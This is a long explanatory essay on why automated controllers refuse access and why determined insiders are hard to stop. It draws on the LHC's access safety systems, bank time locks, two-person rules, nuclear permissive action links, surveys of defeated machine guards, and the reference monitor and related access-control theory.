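# Automated controllers that refuse access, and why a determined insider is hard to keep out

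## What it means for a controller to refuse access

A controller is an automatic system that carries out or refuses requests to act on something protected. It may be a relay behind a door, a program on a server or, in recent years, a language model. It applies access restrictions, which are rules about who or what may reach a place, a resource or a command, and under which conditions. Most requests come from people who work at the site, and the controller grants most requests. The designer has to decide what the controller will refuse even to these people, and how hard it should be for one of them to get round a refusal.

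A locked door is the simplest case. In a chemical plant, for example, gas detectors in a pump hall might report to a controller that also runs the electric lock on the hall's door. When a detector registers toxic gas, the alarm sounds and the controller keeps the door locked. An engineer who works in the hall most days arrives with a valid badge and wants to go in to see what has happened to the pump.

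She holds the badge against the reader, and the badge transmits a number. The number only claims an identity. Authentication then establishes who is making the request. Mattukat and Lichter (2026), in *A Catalog of User Authentication Patterns*, sort the evidence into something the person knows, such as a PIN, something the person possesses, such as a smart card, and a bodily feature, such as an iris. The badge is a credential, which is anything a requester presents as proof of identity or permission. An operator who worries about lost badges will also ask for a PIN or an iris scan.

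Suppose the engineer passes. The controller moves on to authorisation, which decides whether this requester may do what she asks. The restriction on the hall admits maintenance engineers with current gas training, and she qualifies. The controller then checks the state of the plant, and here the answer changes, because the gas reading must lie below a set limit and it does not. The decision is a piece of simple logic:

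open the door = identity confirmed AND entry permitted AND hall safe

The controller refuses access if any term in its access rule is false. The door stays bolted, although anyone in the hall can still get out using the inside handle. The controller then logs the time, the badge number and the ground for refusal, but not the person's reason for wanting to go in.

### Permissions and safety conditions

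The engineer faced both a permission, which depends on who asks, and a safety condition, which depends on the state of the world, at that door. While a safety condition is not met, the controller refuses everyone, including the plant manager.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, built separate systems for access control and safety at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel where radiation endangers anyone present while a beam circulates. *LHC Access System*, by Ninin, Delamare and colleagues, describes an access control system that identifies people and checks their authorisations, and an access safety system that stops the beam if anyone intrudes. The safety system can override any task of the access control system at any time. This design let the engineers test the safety functions thoroughly before working on the convenience of the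 badge readers, and ensured that a fault in the complicated badge logic would not expose anyone to the beam.

In its purest form, a safety condition applies to everyone, with no list of people who may enter. Solfaroli (2009), in *MSC Safety during powering*, wrote that no one may enter the underground areas during high-current tests of the LHC's magnets, because CERN could not fully exclude a massive release of helium, a gas that displaces oxygen. Staff enforced this rule by patrolling the area, shutting every door and setting the doors to a "closed" mode. *Redesign and Upgrade of the LHC Access Control System*, by Hakulinen, Di Luca and colleagues, describes that mode as the strictest of a range that operators can set for each zone. In the less strict "restricted" mode, permission to enter also creates a safety condition for the accelerator, because each person who enters takes a physical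 safety tag and an interlock blocks the beam until every tag is back. An interlock is a mechanism that makes an action impossible until a safety condition holds.

Other designs make the whole decision in one calculation. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), writing for the US standards institute NIST, define attribute-based access control as a method that checks attributes of the requester, the protected object and the requested operation, and in some cases environmental conditions, against a policy. The gas reading would be one such condition. This method is flexible, but unless the plant's designers take care, anyone allowed to edit the permissions may also be allowed to edit the gas limit.

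A permission fails when the wrong person presents the right credential, whereas a safety condition fails when the reading is wrong. Silence is hard to interpret because a controller can be unable to distinguish a dead detector from clean air. CERN treats silence as danger, so if the safety controllers lose contact with one another, each puts its equipment into a safe state, which blocks both entry and beam. This causes some needless stoppages, and Ninin and colleagues had to tune the communication settings in the first months of operation to limit them.

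### Why the refusal sits in the machine

The plant could put up a notice forbidding entry during a gas alarm instead of installing a lock. Designers prefer the lock for five reasons: honest mistakes, haste, coercion of staff, stolen credentials and malice.

Honest mistakes are probably the most common cause of refusals. People go to the wrong door, or forget that a training certificate has lapsed. Over five days of maintenance in 2011, the LHC's access points refused 311 of 11,117 attempted passages, about 2.8 per cent, according to Ladzinski, Delamare and colleagues in *Access Safety Systems*. The rate was 4 per cent in the service areas and below 1 per cent in the tunnel. The count does not separate the causes, though the engineers mention backpacks that blocked a light sensor. Human guards make mistakes too. At CERN's older accelerators, control-room operators watched the entrances by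 video, but the LHC had too many entrances and visitors for that to seem reliable. CERN therefore installed booths that work like air locks and hold one person. Pressure sensors in the floor, infrared radar and photocells are there to detect a second person slipping through.

Haste is harder to document, but one accident closely resembles the plant example. On 26 October 2019 a pump failed at a station in Odessa, Texas, where the company Aghorn handled water containing hydrogen sulphide, a toxic gas. According to the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), an alarm for the pump's oil level registered at 6:38 p.m., and five minutes later an automatic call went to an employee, who drove out to find the cause. The gas overcame him in the pump house. CSB investigators found that his wife, after some hours without news, drove to the station with their two children at about 9:30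 p.m. and apparently went into the pump house to look for him. Both adults died.

CSB's *Hydrogen Sulfide Release at Aghorn Operating Waterflood Station* (2021) found that Aghorn had almost no written procedures, so the case is not evidence that good instructions would have failed the employee. A staff manual would not have reached his wife, who did not work there, but a locked gate would have stood in her way. The gates were unlocked because that was the custom while an employee was on site, and the board recommended that employees lock them on entering and on leaving. An automatic lock controlled by the station's gas alarm might not have worked, because the alarm panel was receiving no signals from its detectors that night. Only a controller that treated a missing signal as danger, as CERN's does, would have kept the entrance locked.

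Coercion works on whoever can open the door. An intruder who threatens the plant's shift supervisor will get into the hall if the supervisor's code opens it. Threatening people gains nothing if nobody on site can open the hall, provided the intruder knows that.

A guard who follows the written rule "badge holders only" will admit a thief carrying a stolen badge. A controller can require further proof of identity. The LHC's booths compare the iris of the person inside with the identity on the badge, and Mattukat and Lichter list iris recognition as a way to limit the damage from credential theft in systems with particularly high security needs. Stronger proof takes more time and equipment, so organisations vary how much they require. *NIST SP 800-63B-4* (Temoshok, Choong and colleagues, 2025), the current US guideline on digital authentication, sets technical requirements for three levels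 of assurance. An operator can require more proof for a command that opens a valve than for access to the staff newsletter.

Malice is the clearest reason to use a lock rather than a notice. A lock stops someone who has decided to ignore a notice, as long as that person controls nothing the lock depends on.

The drawback is that the controller also refuses the engineer when she is right. She may know which valve would stop the leak, but the controller cannot take that into account. Designers therefore often add an override, a deliberate way to set a refusal aside in an emergency, but they must then protect the override too.

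### Refusal as a design pattern

Industrial plants, banks and computer systems all face this problem, and engineers address it with design patterns. A design pattern is a written description of a reusable solution to a recurring problem, including the competing considerations and the consequences of using it. The architect Christopher Alexander introduced the idea for buildings, and software engineers later adopted it.

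*Architectural Patterns for Enabling Application Security* (Yoder and Barcalow, 1997) presents an early set of security patterns, using a military base as an example. A base with many entrances is expensive to guard, so the Single Access Point pattern sends everyone through one gate. The Check Point pattern puts the checks at that gate, and the responses to a failed check, into one component, so an organisation can change its policy without rebuilding everything else. The responses get stricter with repeated failures. Someone who mistypes a password once or twice gets another try, while three or four failures in a row may lock the account. Both patterns also concentrate risk. Yoder and Barcalow warn that the single gate is only as secure as the steps leading up to it, and that the checking component can become the weak spot of the whole application.

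Microsoft publishes a simpler version called Gatekeeper, a separate component that only validates requests and has no access to data. It too can become a single point of failure. The reference monitor sets a stricter standard for the same component, which must check every request, be tamperproof and be small enough to verify.

*SecuRe* (2025) distinguishes a security pattern, which describes a solution as a concept, from a security design pattern, which specifies the components and how they behave. "Check everyone at one door" is a concept. The design specifies whether the bolt stays shut when the power fails, so two plants that share the concept can differ on this.

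### Insiders and what they control

An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to a system, knowledge of it, or both. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), includes people who had access in the past, so the engineer, who knows where the detectors hang, is still an insider after she resigns. It also covers harm that insiders cause unintentionally. Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency's September 2026 revision added material on employees who leave involuntarily. Programs count as insiders here because organisations now give AI agents broad and often lasting permissions, a practice that worries one of the security specialists in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*.

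A determined insider is one who intends to break the restriction and will spend time and effort on it. The sequence at the hall door would not reveal her, because authentication establishes who she is and authorisation establishes what she may do, but neither determines why she has come. On a day without gas, an engineer who means to repair the pump and one who means to wreck it present the same badge, pass the same checks and leave the same log entry.

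Counting failed attempts catches a stranger who is guessing passwords, but not a determined insider who has a valid one. Monitoring behaviour helps somewhat more. Mattukat and Lichter include a pattern in which the system learns how a user handles a device and compares each session with that profile. But the pattern is meant to detect when somebody else has taken over, and the insider is using their own account. Mika Aalto, chief executive of the security company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that the search is for "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone under observation is an authorised user.

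Designers can reduce what a valid credential opens. CERN linked its access points to the tool in which staff plan their work, so that during technical stops the doors admit people only for planned maintenance. Ladzinski and colleagues explain that the aim was to shorten the queues that formed because operators were checking each request against the plan by hand. The link also improves security, because an engineer with bad intentions now needs a scheduled job as well as her badge. It offers less protection if she schedules the jobs herself.

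How far the insider gets depends much more on which parts of the system she controls than on her rank or motive. The table lists the possibilities roughly in order of how far each would get her.

| What the insider controls | What goes wrong at the hall door | What still stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | The controller correctly identifies an authorised engineer and admits her for a purpose that nobody approved. | The gas limit, and every door that her badge does not open |
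| The sensors | The controller applies the right rule to a false gas reading. | The check of her permission |
| The software | The program in the controller no longer applies the rule that its owners wrote. | Anything outside that program, such as a separate circuit |
| The keys | She can make badges, or approve software, that the controller accepts as genuine. | Safety conditions that do not rely on those keys |
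| The rule itself | She raises the gas limit or adds a name to the list. Every part works as designed, and the door opens. | Other people who review changes to the rules |

The keys in the fourth row are signing keys, secret numbers that an issuer uses to vouch for credentials or software. Anyone who has the number can do the same.

An insider may have the access in one row of the table without the access in the rows above it. A technician who calibrates the gas detectors, for example, may have no badge for the hall. Control of one part can also lead to control of another, as when a software flaw exposes a signing key. Designers therefore make sure that no single part determines the outcome. The French nuclear safety authority feared that the LHC's programmable safety controllers might all fail in the same way, and asked CERN to reinforce them. CERN added a hard-wired loop that stops the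 beam after an intrusion, whatever the programs do. The authority was concerned about accidental faults, but the loop would also work against an insider who controlled only the software.

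## Time locks, two-person rules and machine interlocks, 1870s to 1960s

Machines that refuse access to their own users are much older than computers. By the 1870s American banks had combination locks that few burglars could open in a night. These locks put staff in more danger, because robbers turned to the people who knew the combination. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, robbers would kidnap a banker or shopkeeper, march him to the safe and threaten him until he opened it. A 1938 newspaper account in Papers Past, a New Zealand archive of digitised newspapers, adds that gangs watched a bank to learn who set the combination at closing, broke into his home after midnight and, if threats failed, burned his feet with a lamp.

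### The vault that the cashier cannot open

James Sargent, an American lock maker, used a time lock to prevent the cashier from opening the safe at night. A time lock holds a safe shut for a period set in advance, such as Friday evening to Monday morning, the example in Invention & Technology's *The Glory Of American Locks*. According to Safeguard Safes' *The Origins of the S&G Time Lock*, Sargent built one in 1873 from lock parts and two kitchen clocks. In May 1874 he fitted it to the vault door of the First National Bank in Morrison, Illinois, where it stayed in use for nearly forty years.

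In a combination lock, a small bar called the fence drops into notches in the wheels when the numbers line up, and this frees the bolt. Sargent's earliest model blocked the fence, as *Sargent & Greenleaf, Rochester, New York* explains, so the right numbers had no effect until the clock had run down:

vault opens = combination correct AND set time has passed

An employee sets the hours on the time lock at closing and shuts the door with the clock inside it. Until those hours have passed, the cashier and the bank's president can no more open the lock than a burglar can. A gang that drags the cashier out of bed at midnight has a hostage who cannot open the door, so they can only hold him until the bank opens and other people arrive.

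If a vault had no time lock, robbers could still get in by threatening someone who knew the combination. When robbers raided the Manhattan Savings Institution in New York in 1878, they tied up the janitor in his apartment above the bank and forced him at gunpoint to give them the combination of the outer vault door. According to CrimeReads' *The Heist of the Century*, they threatened to come back and kill him if the numbers were wrong. The combination worked, and the gang used wedges and hammers to break into the steel safe behind the door.

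The protection also depends on what the robber believes. During the 1876 raid on the First National Bank of Northfield, Minnesota, the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, insisted that he could not open the time lock. The safe was unlocked, but the robbers believed him and never tried the door. They left with $26.70 and missed about $15,000, according to *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, a history by the OCC, the US banking regulator. They murdered Heywood. A time lock cannot protect a cashier from robbers who think he is lying, or who come during opening hours, when the lock is off.

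Burglars responded to time locks with dynamite, which worked without a cashier's cooperation. The time lock also takes power away from everyone except the employee who sets the clock at closing, who can set it to run out at two in the morning.

### Two holders, and the odds of collusion

Sargent had patented another remedy in 1868. His patent model, now at the Hagley Museum, has two locks on one set of bolts. The owner can set them so that either lock frees the bolts, in case the other breaks, or so that both must open, which requires two people with different combinations to come to the vault. Sargent recommended the second setting to banks because burglars sometimes forced "the single holder of the combination" to open the vault.

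Requiring both locks, rather than either one, makes robbery harder but lockouts more likely. Suppose each lock has a 1 per cent chance of jamming and each holder a 1 per cent chance of giving in to a robber, all independently. If either lock alone can open the vault, the bank is locked out only when both jam, a chance of 0.01 per cent, but a robber succeeds if either holder gives in, a chance of about 2 per cent. If both locks are required, the chance of a lockout rises to about 2 per cent and the robber's chance of success falls to 0.01 per cent.

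A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together before something sensitive can happen. Software designers later adopted the idea as separation of duty. The rule protects against a frightened employee, and also against a corrupt one unless she finds a partner. The chance that she will find one is easy to estimate.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the staff would collude. If the employer assigns partners at random, a corrupt insider gets a willing one 1 per cent of the time. If she may choose her own partner and can approach 50 colleagues, she fails only if all 50 are unwilling:

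chance of finding at least one = 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

Her chance has risen from 1 per cent to about 39 per cent, although the staff are as honest as before. An employer using a two-person rule therefore has good reason to choose the pairs itself and to do it late.

The calculation assumes that each colleague's willingness is independent of the others' and of the insider's own. Real workplaces break this assumption. Corruption may cluster in particular teams, so a corrupt insider probably works in one of them, and even a partner assigned to her is more than 1 per cent likely to be willing. She also knows her colleagues and will start with the one who has debts or a grievance. If choosing carefully raises her chance with each person to 5 per cent, asking ten people gives her a 40 per cent chance of finding an accomplice.

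A two-person rule also depends a good deal on colleagues reporting anyone who asks them to help break it. If one honest colleague in ten does so, and a report ends the attempt, each approach the insider makes has a 1 per cent chance of success and a 9.9 per cent chance of exposure. Her overall chance of success then cannot exceed 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 per cent, however many people she asks.

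The same mistake about independence affects rules meant to catch errors. If five checkers each miss a mistake one time in ten, all five will miss it only one time in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, tests that reasoning against a 2007 incident in which an American bomber flew from North Dakota to Louisiana with six live nuclear warheads that nobody had meant to load. Each person responsible for a check could assume that somebody else had looked. Handlers checked the missiles against an outdated schedule. The ground crew did not wait for that inspection and did not look through the small windows that show whether a warhead is real. Nobody at the control centre checked the identification numbers that the driver called in, and the navigator did not look at the wing carrying the live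 missiles.

If two people each know half of a four-digit code, either one has only 100 possibilities left to try instead of 10,000. A better method is to give one person a random four-digit number and the other the four-digit number that must be added to it to produce the code, dropping any fifth digit. Neither number alone gives any information about the code.

Anderson also describes a more general scheme, which Blakley and Shamir invented independently in 1979. The secret is the point where a sloping line crosses an axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the secret. One holder alone learns nothing about it, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. If five people hold points, the two-person rule can still be followed when someone is ill, but a corrupt holder has four possible partners instead of one.

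### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The two-person rule and the coded lock came to nuclear weapons together. Fred Iklé, an analyst at RAND, then an Air Force think tank, studied the danger that somebody might set off an American weapon without orders. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves. In a later recollection, reproduced in Isegoria's *Nuclear Explosion*, Iklé wrote that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon and could have detonated it alone. His study had also recommended that two people always be in charge of critical controls.

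The worry became urgent in Europe, where the United States had placed weapons with its NATO allies. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory toured the bases with members of Congress in late 1960. *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Burr, 2014) relays Agnew's recollection that at one base he saw German fighter-bombers armed with American bombs and guarded by a young American sentry. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilots ran out and prepared to take off without authority. The sentry was unsure, and Agnew told him to shoot at the bombs. In the version that Anderson quotes, the sentry meant to shoot the pilot. With either response, a second sentry would hardly have helped against a whole squadron.

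President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit them with locks, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No 160*, dated 6 June 1962, committed the government to buy "permissive links" for all nuclear weapons under NATO commands, whether American or allied forces held them. These devices, later called permissive action links, are coded locks that keep a weapon inoperable until they receive the right number.

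Under a two-person rule alone, two custodians who conspire can use the weapon they guard. A coded lock separates possession of the weapon from the ability to use it. If a higher headquarters keeps the code, the weapon will not work even if everyone at the base conspires. They would also need an accomplice at headquarters, whom they may never have met.

The lock also affects motives, as a time lock does. According to OpEdNews' *The U S Nuclear Presence*, an official named Pender doubted that such a device could prevent an ally from seizing a weapon, but thought it would "probably remove the primary motive for seizure".

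Historians of the device disagree about whom it was meant to stop. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, listed four possible aims in a memo attached to the order: to guard against "an individual psychotic", to meet the legal and political requirements of American control, to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces under the stress of a crisis or battle, and to make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner arranged these aims by technical difficulty, so their sequence is weak evidence for Anderson's view that listing the psychotic first shows how seriously officials took that danger.

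Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, argues that the locks were for weapons that allies held or an enemy might capture, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. This fits the scope of Kennedy's order, which covered weapons in Europe but not the long-range missiles in the United States. But the government did not necessarily trust all its own troops. Wiesner expected the locks to deter unauthorised use by any forces holding the weapons, and Bellovin himself mentions that a junior officer might fire one out of desperation.

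The armed forces resisted the locks. Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, gives two reasons: officers resented the suggestion that they could not be trusted, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. Engineers at the Sandia weapons laboratory called this the always/never problem, because a weapon should always work on a proper order and never without one. Sargent's two settings involved the same choice. Wiesner answered that headquarters could release the number to the American custodian in the field if circumstances demanded. The weapon would then be as ready as before, but its security would again depend on the custodian. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that locked weapons could be kept close to the front because Soviet troops who overran them would not be able to use them.

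Fitting the locks was slow, and some weapons in Greece or Turkey still had none in 1974. The Soviet Union turned down an American offer of the technology in 1971. It preferred three-party control by the military, the KGB and a political officer, who answered to different superiors and so were less likely to share a motive.

For years, the launch locks on American Minuteman missiles gave little protection. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, reported that everyone knew the combination, which Bellovin gives as 00000000. *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence?* quotes an account in which Robert McNamara, who had insisted on the locks as defence secretary, told Blair decades later that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged". Bellovin notes that these locks controlled the missile and were separate from the permissive action links inside warheads. The zeros did not surprise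 him, given how much the Pentagon feared a lock that would not open. Blair also told Burr that two members of a Minuteman crew could have composed a valid launch order for the entire strategic missile force. A two-person rule could not stop those two if they acted together.

### Interlocks that workers defeat

The officers who had the lock's code set to zeros were presumably loyal and saw the lock as an obstacle to their job. Factory workers often see the interlocks on their machines the same way.

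A press or a lathe has a movable guard, such as a door or a hood, in front of its dangerous parts. Closing the guard operates a switch, and the control circuit allows the machine to run only while that switch signals a closed guard:

machine may move = guard closed AND start command given

Opening an interlocked guard breaks the circuit and stops the moving parts. If the parts take time to stop, another device can keep the guard locked until they do. European law also required that the machine stop, or be unable to start, if part of the interlock was missing or faulty.

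An interlock lets a machine run when a switch is in the closed position, which is supposed to mean that the guard is closed. The operator works next to the switch all day and can put it in that position while the guard is open. European standard EN 1088 therefore required that nobody be able to defeat an interlock in a simple way, by hand or with a readily available object.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, investigated for the German accident insurers how often protective devices on machines are defeated and why. The general questionnaire, one of two they used, drew 940 replies, about 65 per cent of them from inspectors and safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that just under 37 per cent of protective devices were defeated, permanently or temporarily. Safety specialists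 employed by firms estimated just under a third. These figures are opinions, but later publications have tended to present the 37 per cent as a measured rate.

The second questionnaire covered 202 actual cases, which inspectors had discovered or employees had shown them. Every machine in it had a defeated guard, so it cannot measure how often guards are defeated, but it is much better evidence of the reasons. About a quarter of the operators said the work went faster or they produced more. Many wanted a clear view of the tool or the workpiece. About 8 per cent said they could clear faults more efficiently, about 7 per cent said they could set up the machine faster, and over 9 per cent said the work required defeating the guard. Only 3 per cent saw it as a sporting challenge.

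Managers tolerated the practice in almost 60 per cent of cases. Of the operators, 14 per cent said the firm expected it and 10 per cent reported strong pressure from colleagues. In 19 cases the manufacturer's own service or installation staff had shown how to do it. The job took 12 minutes on average.

Operators also thought working with a defeated guard was fairly safe. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added danger at 2.53, whereas the inspectors rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attributed the gap to experience, since someone who has worked a thousand times without injury comes to believe that nothing will happen. There had nevertheless been 27 accidents and 13 near misses on the machines in the sample, though the defeated guards may not have caused all of them.

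These workers were determined insiders, although hardly any meant harm. Honest workers become determined insiders when a restriction obstructs their job. Defeating a guard can also endanger others. Workers who had defeated a guard for a special task left it that way for normal running in more than two thirds of cases, and 5 per cent of the operators did not know that their machine's guard was out of action.

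### Removing the motive

On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the machines where workers had defeated a guard for automatic running or for setting up, there was no safe way to do the task with the guard working. A stronger switch on these machines would have stopped the work or led workers to devise a more elaborate bypass. Many of those questioned asked for penalties for defeating guards.

*Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, concludes that designers should give more weight to what users need, and so reduce the incentive to defeat safeguards. If an operator defeats a guard to watch the cutting tool, the designer can fit a better window, or add a mode in which the machine moves slowly with the guard open while the operator holds down a button. Newer machines were affected too, as 58 per cent of those in the 2006 cases dated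 from 1995 or later. *Protection against manipulation*, from the safety company Pilz, explains that the successor standard, EN ISO 14119, covers measures against defeat across a machine's whole life.

It is hard to tell how much this has helped. Between 2020 and 2022 the insurers surveyed 839 people, mostly safety professionals, who estimated that firms had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports that 57.3 per cent of respondents believed the practice had declined over ten years. But the survey is hard to compare with the 2006 study, because it asked about machines in every industry and the earlier study asked about protective devices in metalworking firms. In wood and metal firms the newer estimate was 39.6 per cent of machines, which gives little sign of a decline.

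Interlocks were defeated on an estimated 33 per cent of machines where superiors tolerated it, against 22.9 per cent where they did not. Willingness to defeat interlocks evidently clusters by workplace, which undermines the two-person rule's assumption that each person decides independently whether to break a restriction.

Better design helps most where the guard gets in the way of the task. It helps less when workers defeat guards to work faster, because almost any guard adds a few seconds and a worker on a tight production target will notice them. Respondents to the newer survey accordingly wanted changes in both design and management, with 72.4 per cent choosing intelligent safeguards, including controllers that detect when somebody has defeated a guard, and 66.9 per cent choosing a clear commitment from management.

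## The reference monitor and the limits of proof, 1972 to 1988

By the early 1970s, many people could share one computer from separate terminals, and some wrote their own programs. The programs that kept them out of one another's files ran on the same machine. Unlike a machine operator, who has to reach a guard's switch to defeat it, a user could attack these protections by writing code.

### A malicious user on a shared computer

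The US Air Force stored secret and unclassified information on the same computers, and people with different security clearances needed to use them. Its usual solution, which was expensive, was to clear every user for the most secret item on the machine. Anderson (1972) remarked in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* that this eliminated the threat from insiders "by definition". The consultant James Anderson had assembled the study's panel from universities, industry and government, and it thought secure shared computers might cut the cost of handling classified data by 20 to 40 per cent.

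The panel's main concern was the malicious user, who already has legitimate access and tries to get more. Some people in the Air Force thought it paranoid to worry about an enemy agent inside the organisation. According to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972), the panel preferred the broader term "malicious user" because it avoided arguments about motive. The same defence would have to stop both a spy and a disgruntled clerk.

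Manufacturers had designed the protections in computers of the time to contain accidents. If a faulty program strayed into another user's memory, the hardware would usually stop it. A system that survived these random errors could still fail against a hostile programmer, who could spend weeks looking for one request that the designers had forgotten to check.

Organisations had hired teams to test their computers by trying to break in, and every team the panel knew of had succeeded. The panel doubted the value of such tests anyway, because a failed attempt shows only that one team did not find a way in. The panel wanted a design that people could show to be secure, which meant deciding in advance what they would have to show.

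### The reference monitor at the hall door

The panel proposed the reference monitor, a mechanism that stands between every program and everything the program might use. When a program tries to read a file, change a setting or start another program, the reference monitor checks whether the program's user is allowed to do that, and blocks the attempt if not. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism, that every request pass through it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely.

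The pump hall shows what goes wrong when any one of these is missing. Suppose the plant's central computer runs the door's access rule and also holds the maintenance schedule and programs the engineers wrote for themselves.

If the mechanism is open to tampering, the engineer can leave the rule alone and change a value it depends on. The gas limit is a number in the computer's memory, and if her own program can write to that part of memory, she can raise the limit above today's reading. The controller then opens the door and logs a normal entry.

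The quality of the mechanism hardly matters if some requests bypass it. For example, the plant might have a program that tests the bolt once a month by moving it. The programmer saw no need for a gas check, so the program sends its command straight to the lock. Anyone who can start the test can open the door during an alarm. Anderson concluded that a program exempt from checking becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamperproof and small enough to verify.

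Size matters because someone has to show that the mechanism works in every case. The door's rule has three conditions, each true or false, which makes eight cases. A tester can try all eight and confirm that only one opens the door. If the same rule sits inside a program with 40 independent yes-or-no branches, the program has 2^40 paths, or about 1.1 trillion. Testing them all at a million per second would take nearly 13 days, and with 60 branches it would take more than 36,000 years. A mathematical proof can cover many paths at once, but proofs also get harder as programs grow, and the formal verification of real software began with small programs.

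Anderson's panel tested GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer, against the requirements. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read or print anything, and most of the operating system ran without that confinement, so some requests escaped the check. If the operating system itself is treated as the checking mechanism, that mechanism and its supporting software were 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, which was too much code for anyone to verify. Several teams had also broken into it, so it was not tamperproof either.

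Engineers now use the term trusted computing base for all the hardware and software whose failure would break the restriction. In GCOS III that included nearly the whole operating system. The panel proposed gathering the security functions into a small "security kernel", so that a mistake elsewhere in the operating system would no longer expose the files.

A reference monitor only enforces a list of permissions. The panel assumed that other measures would establish who was at the terminal, guard the building and protect the communication lines. The monitor also cannot stop the engineer from misusing a permission she has.

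### Principles for a controller that refuses

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. They offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious, six of which apply directly to refusing access.

Fail-safe defaults means that the controller refuses access unless it finds a permission. The alternative is to admit everyone except people on a list of exclusions. If a clerk forgets to add an engineer to a list of permissions, the engineer cannot get into the hall and complains the same morning. But if the clerk forgets to add a dismissed contractor to a list of exclusions, the contractor can still get in and has no reason to report it. Both lists will contain mistakes, but people find the mistakes in a list of permissions much sooner.

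The designer of an emergency exit has to choose a default for each direction separately, because refusing passage is not always the safe choice. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the physical example of an emergency exit that outsiders cannot use to enter and insiders may use to leave only in an emergency.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every protected thing. This is Anderson's requirement that no request bypass the mechanism, but Saltzer and Schroeder stated explicitly that it applies during startup, shutdown, recovery and maintenance, when engineers are most likely to suspend the normal rules. They were also wary of programs that save time by remembering the result of a check. For example, a controller that looks up everyone's permissions at midnight and relies on them all day will still admit an engineer the plant dismissed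 at nine that morning.

Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. Authorised people complain within a day if a door refuses them, but nobody notices if it also opens to an unissued badge number, because nobody tries that number in normal work. Ordinary use does not reveal unwanted ways in, so people have to look for them by reading the program line by line, which they can do only if it is short.

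The principle of least privilege is that each person and program should have only the permissions their task needs. If the program that prints the maintenance schedule cannot send commands to the lock, a mistake in it cannot open the hall, and an investigator who finds the hall open has one fewer program to examine. The principle also limits what a determined insider can do with her own account.

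Separation of privilege requires two keys instead of one, as the two-person rule does. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that the principle applied to computers, where the keys can belong to two people, programs or organisations.

Psychological acceptability means that protection should be easy enough to use that people routinely use it correctly. The guards that blocked machine operators' view of their work failed on this point, and the operators defeated them. Saltzer and Schroeder were thinking mainly of mistakes, which they expected users to make if they had to translate what they wanted to protect into an unfamiliar language.

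The principles can conflict. Requiring a second key makes the mechanism more complex, and checking every access takes time, which may tempt staff to prop the door open. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore treated a violation of a principle as a warning that the design needs careful review, since there may be a good reason for the violation.

### How a permission spreads

Least privilege requires somebody to know what each person can do. The natural place to look is an access matrix, a table with a row for each person or program that can act and a column for each thing they can act on. Each cell lists the rights that the person or program in that row has over the thing in that column. A person can also have a column, because one person may hold rights over another.

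Such a table shows only who has access today. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that someone who asks whether a user could ever read a file must also ask whether the user can change the file's permissions, whether the user can change who may change them, and so on. At the plant, for example, two rules might govern how the right to open the hall passes from one person to another:

if the giver owns the door, the giver may let anyone open it

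if a deputy may stand in for someone AND that person may open the door, the deputy may open it

The plant manager owns the door. The plant lets a contractor stand in for the shift supervisor so that somebody can sign time sheets when the supervisor is on holiday. At first, only the manager can open the hall. The table shows what happens next.

| | Hall door | Shift supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Plant manager | own, open | |
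| Shift supervisor | open (added in step 1) | |
| Contractor | open (added in step 2) | stand in |

In step 1, the manager lets the supervisor open the hall. In step 2, the contractor gets the same right as the supervisor's deputy. Nobody has broken a rule. If the manager had checked the contractor's row before step 1, the manager would have found nothing about the door.

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman made this kind of reasoning exact. In their model, only commands can change the matrix. A command tests whether certain rights are present in certain cells and, if they are, carries out a fixed list of operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a row or column. A command leaks a right if it enters that right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands, however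 long, leaks that right.

By this definition, the manager's own decision to let the supervisor in is a leak. Harrison and colleagues therefore advised leaving trusted people out before checking for leaks. The manager should enter the proposed right for the supervisor, delete the manager's own row, and then check whether the right can still spread. In this case it can, so the manager would find out about the contractor before granting the right.

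### No general test for leaks

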